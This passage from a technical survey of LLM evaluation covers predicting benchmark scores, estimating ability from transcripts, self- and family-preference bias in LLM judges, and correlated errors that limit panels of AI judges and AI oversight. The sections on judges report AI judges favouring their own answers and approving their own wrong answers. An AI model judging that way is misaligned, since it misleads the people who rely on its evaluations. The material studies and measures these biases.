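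BenchPress is a recent system of this kind, from Microsoft Research. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the table. BenchPress converts percentages to log-odds, standardizes each benchmark, and predicts the missing scores with

score of m on b = overall level + offset of m + offset of b + u₁(m) v₁(b) + u₂(m) v₂(b)

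The offsets describe how good the model is and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The last two terms account for models being better at some kinds of benchmark than others. They give each model a position in a two-dimensional space, as some maps of models do.

To imitate the release of a new model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using only models released before each one. They revealed a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and compared their predictions for the remaining scores with the actual values. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

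These figures make the predictions look better than they are, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. For example, Grok 3 Beta had 21 published scores. After ten are revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among the eleven scores that were actually predicted, which helps explain the model's low result of 0.5 points. The effect is smaller for the three models with the most scores.

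| Model | Published scores | One revealed | Five revealed | Ten revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

A few scores from the new model still help considerably, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that they help more than additional older models do. Their results for individual models support this. The first ten of the 27 models had 23 to 34 predecessors in the pool, and the last ten had 47 to 59. With one revealed score, the median error was 8.9 points for the first group and 7.3 for the second. With five revealed scores, the median errors were 4.9 and 4.8. Doubling the pool therefore made little difference compared with revealing four more scores, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contain different models.

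The choice of older models in the pool matters more than their number. In another test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the scores of each model in the newest third after revealing three of them. Predictions were better with a pool from the middle third than with one from the oldest third. Removing the models whose scores most resembled the target's also made predictions worse, but removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect.

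Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that predicting a model's scores from those of weaker models alone is outside BenchPress's scope, and they recommend methods that fit explicit scaling trends instead.

### Predicting ability from solved problems

When all strong models pass a benchmark, its scores can't separate them, but they may still solve the problems in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a study from October 2026, examines whether transcripts of correct solutions are enough to predict how well a model does on harder problems.

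The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. They used seven or eight models from one half-year as the pool and eight from the next as the targets. The easy set consisted of problems that the pool's three strongest models all solved, and the researchers gave the predictors only correct transcripts from this set. They measured each model's actual ability separately by applying IRT to the remaining problems.

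The most accurate predictor was pairwise judging. An LLM judge sees two correct transcripts and decides which came from the more capable model. Comparisons within the pool, where the abilities are known, show how strongly the judge reacts to a difference in ability. If the log-odds of its preference rise by k for each unit of ability, comparing target m with pool model r gives

estimated ability of m = ability of r + (log-odds that the judge prefers m) / k

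Suppose k is 2 and the judge prefers the target to a pool model of ability 1 in 73% of comparisons. The log-odds are about 1, so the target's estimated ability is about 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The method averages such estimates and pulls the result towards the pool's mean ability. The opponents, the value of k and the mean all come from the pool, as does the judge, which is one of its three strongest models.

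For 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, averaged over science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A baseline that gave every target the pool's mean ability had an error of 1.37. In units of ability, the typical error was about 0.5, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. This baseline is easy to beat when models are improving, because it doesn't account for improvement. The error also rose from 19% of the baseline's under the original rule for choosing easy problems to 65% under a stricter rule, which counted a problem as easy only if the eight strongest pool models all solved it.

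Pairwise judging failed badly on the mathematics of early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. The pool, from late 2024, contained none. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three targets that were not reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. The method underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the one-parameter IRT model, this is equivalent to predicting a pass rate of 5% to 11% on problems that a reasoning model solves half the time.

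The unfamiliar look of the transcripts explained only part of the error. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, to 3.37, although with only five models this could be chance. Averaging three judges' predictions reduced the error over all eight targets from 3.97 to 2.75, but all three judges came from the same pool. In the next half-year, when the pool included reasoning models, the error on mathematics was 0.27.

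An example in the paper suggests why a new kind of model might mislead a judge. Two models solved the same physics problem, and the judge preferred the one that gave a full derivation but missed a mistake in that derivation. If a judge relies on what answers from capable models usually look like, its preferences may stop reflecting ability when a new training method changes how models write.

Simpler predictors did even worse. One regression used features such as transcript length and how often the model hedged. Its mean squared error on the mathematics of early 2025 was 578, compared with 3.41 for the baseline.

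Greater ability alone did not make pairwise judging worse. In all four subjects, the researchers found no relation between the squared error of pairwise judging and the target's lead in ability over the strongest model in its pool. The error of every other predictor grew with that lead. This is evidence that predictions need not fail for stronger models, but it covers only moderate leads. By the study's overall ability estimates, no target from late 2025 or early 2026 was more than about 0.9 units above the best model in its pool.

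The composition of the pool still mattered. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports that removing the strongest reference models hurt pairwise judging much more than removing the weakest. Strong models are usually the closest comparisons for a new one. Older pools also gave larger errors. For science targets from early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.25 with a pool from late 2025, 0.47 with one from early 2025 and 10.39 with one from 2023. The error grew by a similar amount when the researchers predicted models older than the pool, so the problem was distance from the pool in either direction.

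## Judges that favour their own model family

An LLM judge receives a task, one or more outputs and instructions on what makes an output good. In pointwise judging, it scores each output or checks it against a list of criteria. In pairwise judging, it reads two outputs and picks the better one. Because of position bias, careful researchers run each comparison in both orders, and many count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Some also record the probability the judge assigns to each verdict, which shows how close the decision was.

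A judge may favour a related model because its answers are better or because the judge is biased towards its own family. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to child-safety risks, uses three judges and gives Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate of the seven models tested, at 2.3%. It may have given the safest answers, or the Claude judge may have rated Claude models more favourably than their answers merit. The second explanation is called family preference, or self-preference when a judge favours its own answers. *CAREBench* sets the weights to match human labels, which makes a large distortion less likely, but the failure rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

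### Comparing judges instead of candidates

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that an obvious way of measuring family preference mostly measures quality. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own output, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

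A candidate's support from a judge is its average result, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The across-candidates test takes a judge's support for its own family and subtracts its average support for the other three. By this test, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased, at +0.160, and the Yi judge looks neutral, at −0.004. A second test compares judges on the same candidate. It takes the support a family gets from its own judge and subtracts the average support it gets from the other three judges. The table gives both results. The across-candidates figures for Gemma and Llama are derived from the support figures.

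| Family | Support from own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Difference across candidates | Difference across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Qwen and Yi each gain 7.6 percentage points from their own judges. They looked different because the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

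The arithmetic shows why the first test fails. Each comparison hands out one point in total, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2. The average for the other three is therefore (2 − own support) / 3, and

difference across candidates = own support − (2 − own support) / 3 = (4/3) × (own support − 0.5)

For Qwen, this is 4/3 × 0.120 = 0.160. The formula doesn't use the other judges' scores, so the result would be the same even if every judge had given Qwen 0.620, in which case there would be no family preference.

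Awuni and colleagues write a judge's support for a candidate as

support = 0.5 + quality of the candidate + affinity between judge and candidate

where quality is how far the candidate's average support from all four judges lies above 0.5, and affinity is whatever remains. The difference across candidates equals 4/3 of quality plus affinity. The difference across judges equals 4/3 of affinity alone, because all the judges saw the same candidate. Quality added 0.084 to Qwen's first figure and took 0.080 from Yi's.

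All four lifts are positive, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Across the panel, support was 6.7 points higher when the judge and candidate came from the same family. Llama's lift is weaker evidence of favouritism by its own judge than it appears, because judges that favour their own families also lower the support for other families. Suppose the Llama judge were neutral and each of the other three gave its own family 6.5 extra points in every comparison. Llama meets each rival in a third of its comparisons, so each of those judges would lower Llama's average by about 2 points. Llama would then show a lift of about 2 points without any preference by its own judge. The 95% interval for Llama's measured lift, 0.7 to 6.0 points, includes this value.

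The size of the effect also depends on how the analysis treats ties. The judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. The analysis counted these pairs as ties, so they could not show any family preference. Among the remaining pairs, the lift was 21.1 points, though these pairs overrepresent judges that reversed their verdicts less often. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the estimate was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

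As a check from outside the panel, Awuni and colleagues also had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one researcher under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Adding their verdicts to a statistical model of the judgments raised the family effect from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds, so quality as judged by people did not explain the effect.

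This check could hardly have removed the effect by controlling for quality, because every answer faced one related judge and three unrelated ones. The good answers therefore had no more related judges than the bad ones. It would be more informative to use the human labels to test whether the related judge's extra support goes to answers that people also prefer. If it does, that judge may have noticed merits that the others missed.

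### Human scores and gold panels

Measuring a judge against people can address that possibility. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the same nine models acted as judges. The researchers then fitted a regression:

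judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

The full version also has a term for each quality. The coefficient β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ measures self-preference, and λ measures family preference. For example, if leniency is zero, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, a judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's answer 0.40 when people scored both 0.5. Without the leniency term, a judge that gives everyone high marks would appear to favor itself.

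As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Two older Claude models showed little of this bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models' scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which is comparable to the measured self-preference.

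The regression's results depend on the quality of the human scores. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because they gave nearly everything high marks, and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance averaged only 0.28 out of 1. If the GPT-4o judge credits strengths in GPT-4o's answers that people overlook, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of judges from a family they had left out of the comparison, and found a similar pattern. This makes random human error a less likely explanation, but the pattern could still arise if AI judges in general assess some merits or faults differently from people.

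In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of a panel of three unrelated models as the standard, which they called the gold judgment. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives it. When Qwen2.5-72B was compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the Qwen judge gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, the Llama judge gave Qwen 50.0%, and the panel gave Qwen 54.5%. Qwen appears to favor itself if the Llama judge is the standard, but by the panel's standard both judges undervalued Qwen.

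A gold panel is also a reference pool, and its errors can be as large as the effects it measures. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel agreed with people on 74% of them. It gave the stronger model a win rate of 66%, while people gave that model 63%. This 3-point gap is larger than the 2.1-point self-preference that the same method found for Qwen2.5-14B.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in several languages, combines the two approaches. It measures how far a judge's support for a related model exceeds the human labels, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. This removes the effects of the model's quality and of any general tendency among AI judges to overrate it. On average, GPT-5 favored GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 favored Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6, but GPT-5's result ranged from −6.2 to +12.4 points depending on the criterion.

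### When the judge's own answer is better

People often argue that strong models should prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Researchers can test this directly on tasks with known solutions. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming.

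Much of the self-preference was justified. In mathematics comparisons where only one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own answer. When its own answer was wrong, however, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 such comparisons, and the judge chooses it every time it is correct. In the other five, the judge chooses its own wrong answer four times. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are deserved, or 96%, although it favours itself in 80% of the cases where it is wrong. It ends up with 99 wins instead of 95, which is a small distortion in the overall score, but all of it comes from questions where the judge is supposed to catch the model's mistakes.

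Choosing one's own wrong answer need not be favoritism either. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognize the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Self-preference is then

probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing the other model's wrong answer

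Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers on MMLU with an average probability of 35.5%, of which 0.3 percentage points were specific to its own answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average probability was 62.0%, of which 19.3 points were specific to its own answers. The 89.6% average is therefore a poor estimate for any one judge, especially because it includes judges that favored the other model's wrong answers over their own.

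The control also resolves an apparent contradiction about model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that self-preference shrank as models grew, from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2.1 for the 14B version. But a judge that guesses picks its own answer 50% of the time. If that answer deserves to win only 8% of the time, the judge scores 42 points on their measure without favouring anyone. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same answers, they found no remaining self-preference in the 0.5B model, but 9.2 points in the 14B model and 11.9 in the 32B model. These figures cover only comparisons that the judge should have lost. Larger models lose less often, so the bias affects fewer of their results.

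Judges can still favour their own outputs when they grade against checkable criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this bias as a ratio, where 1 means that a judge is equally lenient toward its own failures and another model's. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet had failed, the ratio for GPT-5 was 1.46 on a medical benchmark and 5.45 on a programming benchmark. The programming figure is based on only 209 cases and has a wide interval, from 3.07 to 12.80, but even the lower end is well above 1.

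Asking judges to reason before they decide gave mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the other model's wrong answer as a control, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models seemed to favor themselves more.

### Familiar text

One explanation for the remaining preference is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it. Models with similar training tend to assign high probability to the same wording, and a judge may give higher marks to text it can predict easily.

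Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to the judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when judge and author were related and −1.38 when they were not, so a typical token was about twice as probable to a related judge. Adding this measure to their statistical model reduced the family effect from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, a drop of 61%. This doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the preference, because shared training could independently make a relative's text more predictable and make the judge favour the kind of answer its relative writes.

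Chen, Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style. In one pairing, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. But rewriting may also narrow the difference in quality between two answers. That alone would lower the self-preference score of a weak judge that often guesses, because the gold panel's win rate would move closer to 50%.

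### Recent judges disagree

Two studies from 2026 tested recent models and reached opposite conclusions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The main measure compares judges on the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

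All eight judges favored their own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. Judges also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it isn't separate evidence of family preference.

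The study again shows that a judge's win rate for itself can be misleading. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competitors, but still rated them more favourably than the other judges did. Raw scores can also mislead. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, evidently because it marked its competitors' answers down by even more. The physicians' review of the answers was unfinished when the study appeared, so the study's only standard of quality is the judgement of the other seven judges.

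In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections of story elements rather than passages of text. Each model made 30 selections, each of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten models then scored all 300 selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, the average self-preference was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection the same score.

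The result depends partly on that exclusion. With all ten judges included, average self-preference was indistinguishable from zero only if the analysis let it vary between judges, and in that analysis it varied considerably. Some judges may therefore favor themselves while others do the reverse, even when the average is near zero.

The material being judged is a more likely reason for the disagreement between the two studies than the statistics, which explain little of it. Each study compares judges on the same material and accounts for its quality. The story elements were sentences that the models had not written, so a judge could not recognize its own wording or find it easier to predict. Self-preference appeared in the medical answers but not in the selections of story elements, as would be expected if it works mainly through wording.

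Chae and colleagues argue instead that familiarity can't be an important cause, because a judge's own selections should have been familiar to it. Each model had recognizable selection habits, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. This is evidence against familiarity as a cause if the term includes familiarity with a model's own choices, but the experiment did not test familiarity with a model's own prose. The two studies also used different judges, and one used scores while the other used rankings. Testing the same judges on both selections and prose would give clearer evidence than either study alone.

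### Showing and hiding names

The medical study suggests that hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 questions, labeling every answer with its model's name. The bias was slightly lower with the names shown (1.15 places) than with them hidden (1.24).

Other labels had a much larger effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally and described each as either "your own selection" or another language model's. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges showed the effect. Labelling a research proposal as the judge's own also raised its overall score, by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered its feasibility score.

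The two findings are compatible. A label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" names the model that wrote the answer, but the judge may not recognise that name as its own, and the name's reputation can sway every judge. The label "Your own selection" explicitly identifies the answer as the judge's own. Removing such labels is worthwhile, especially when a model reviews its own drafts, but it won't remove a preference based on the text itself.

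### How much results change

Awuni and colleagues estimated the practical effect by changing the panel of judges. Panels with one judge related to one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't explain all of this difference, because any change of judges alters some verdicts. The Gemma judge alone differed from the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because it often chose whichever answer came first.

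One biased judge can change which model ranks first. *K-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on scientists' real requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and a contestant. After adjusting for the other judges' scores, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models. It was the only judge to rank itself first, which it did by scoring Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29.

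When models' scores are further apart, the same kind of bias can leave the ranking almost unchanged. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a Claude judge and a GPT judge on agents that interact with simulated users. The Claude judge gave all agents higher scores than the GPT judge did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents on a seven-point scale. Still, the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.92. With only two judges, the extra 0.75 points could come from the Claude judge favoring Claude agents, the GPT judge undervaluing them, or both.

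Removing the judge from a model's own family is a natural way to test for favoritism, but it can also change the scoring rule. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, uses a majority vote of three judges. With only two judges, both must agree, so every model's score falls. *DistressBench* therefore compared each model's drop with the drop expected from removing that particular judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell by 0.019 points without the Gemini judge, less than the expected 0.023, so there was no sign of favoritism. The rankings with and without related judges had a correlation of 0.945, and the largest move, five places, came from the stricter voting rule.

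Replacing the judge doesn't show whether it favoured its own model family if all the systems being compared are equally related to it. *User as Code* (2026) compared memory systems for AI assistants, first with a Gemini judge and then with a Claude judge. On one benchmark, the leading system's advantage over a competitor grew from 6.1 to 7.5 points under the Claude judge, which the paper takes as evidence that the Gemini judge had not distorted the comparison. But every system used the same Gemini model to write its answers, so a preference for Gemini's text would have raised all the scores together and left the gaps much as they were. The Claude judge scored every system 2 to 6 points lower on that benchmark, which could mean that the Gemini judge had such a preference or that the Claude judge was stricter.

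## Errors shared by judges, question writers and the models under test

A judge that favors no model family can still score a model wrongly if the two make the same mistakes. Without an answer key, an LLM judge has to rely on its own ability to answer the question, so it tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself and reject right answers it would have missed.

Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly and marks a target model's answer right whenever it matches the judge's own. A weaker target answers 60 correctly, all among the judge's 80. Both models miss another 20 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 12 of them, so the target scores 72. A stronger target answers 90 correctly, including the judge's 80. The judge marks the other ten correct answers wrong but accepts six of the target's ten wrong answers because they match its own,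 so the target scores 86. The measured gap between the two targets is 14 points, while the true gap is 30.

When questions have only two possible answers, the ranking can even reverse. A target that correctly answers every question the judge does, plus 5 more, disagrees with the judge 5 times and scores 95 out of 100, while one that correctly answers 15 more scores only 85. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking always reverses on two-answer questions if every target correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real models miss some of those questions. When Llama 3 70B judged the ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

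*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same compression with 71 models on HELM's version of MMLU. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

### Measuring agreement beyond accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure, error consistency, that subtracts this expected agreement. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and c_obs is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong,

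c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

An error consistency of 0 means that the models' errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which keeps the last formula but changes both of its ingredients. With p₁(o) and p₂(o) for the probabilities that the models give to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ for their average probabilities on the correct option,

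c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

For example, two models might each answer 100 four-option questions with complete certainty and get 80 right. Both are right on 72 questions and wrong on 12, and they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 12. Observed agreement is 0.81 and expected agreement is 0.653, so CAPA is 0.45. Error consistency is 0.50 because it also counts the three questions where the models chose different wrong options as agreement.

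CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. On two-option questions, two identical models that always give each option a probability of one half get a CAPA of 0. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so this probably doesn't drive their results.

In one test of judges, 39 models answered 8,707 hard questions from MMLU-Pro, once with answer options and once without. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

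Across all models, the marks a judge gave correlated with the models' similarity to that judge at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since better models deserve higher marks and also resemble a good judge more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. The experiment can't show that shared errors cause the higher marks, because models that make similar mistakes may also write similarly, and a judge could be responding to the writing.

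### More capable models share more errors

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, so even unrelated models would tend to choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate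 how often wrong answers to each question coincide.

The factors that best predict shared errors differ between the two leaderboards. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer more often than an average pair, by 13.5 percentage points of the questions both models missed. A shared developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. Models from different companies can also be closely alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

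Some error correlations overstate how much models share mistakes, because of how error is defined. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who say 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors, because both errors vary only with the outcome.

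### What a panel of judges adds

Evaluators often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. If n judges have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1) r)

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

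effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Five judges with r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

Three studies apply this formula to real panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families label sentence pairs that 100 people had also labeled. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers, including five small open-weight models with two prompts each.

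| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier judges came from different developers and were right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's panel, judges from different families correlated almost as strongly as judges from the same family (0.39 versus 0.44), and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference (0.34 versus 0.53), so using a new family helped more there than using a new prompt.

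Judges' errors are correlated partly because every judge is more likely to miss hard items. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. This suggests that difficulty for people explains little of the correlation, though items that are easy for people may still be hard for models.

AI judges can all agree and still be wrong, because they share errors. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that average pairwise correlation can understate the risk of models all failing together. All 15 models in its frontier pool failed on the same 3.3% of one set of questions, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise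 correlation predicted 0.11%. Wrong official answers would produce the same pattern, and 16 of them among the 480 questions would be enough.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. Kohli's panel roughly matched its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and lost to it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but finding the best member takes human labels. The effective number also doesn't predict accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open-weight ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, yet the majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

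The effective size of a panel of LLM judges also depends on what the panel is used for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on whether a label was right. The same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per item when used to estimate how human opinion divides between the labels. In smaller panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker but less redundant ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The search for these replacements used human labels.

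Ignoring the correlation between judges can make noise look statistically significant. Ten judges that each compare 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether one side was significantly better. On one category of questions, a test that treated each vote as a separate observation gave a significant result in 79% of the draws, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did so in 52%. On mathematics questions, the two tests almost never disagreed in this way.

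### A panel with one working judge

A judge can also fail to add information by approving nearly everything. An early version of OpenTWBench, the Taiwanese benchmark, kept a question only if all three judges approved it. Huang and colleagues found that the judges approved 99%, 92% and 36% of the questions. The two lenient judges together could have rejected at most 9%, while the third rejected 64%, so in practice the third judge decided which questions were kept.

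Approval rates alone can't show which judge is right, since a lenient judge would be correct if nearly all the questions were good. Huang and colleagues therefore tested ten candidate judges on items with three kinds of planted defects: a wrong official answer, a fact that the source didn't support, and malformed options. Every judge they considered competent caught all the planted defects, and the remaining disagreements were about taste, such as whether a question was interesting. One of the judges that passed then checked the official answers against the source text and rejected 256 of 2,939 questions.

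Testing a judge on deliberately damaged questions requires no human labels, because the researchers know which items they damaged. But a judge that catches every planted defect may still reject many good questions or miss subtler errors that it would make itself.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers sometimes combine many cheap verdicts from a judge with a few true labels, using the labels to estimate and remove the judge's average error, as in the correction for predicted scores described earlier. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much labeling this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts on a target and the true results. Even with unlimited verdicts, n true labels are worth at most

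n / (1 − ρ²)

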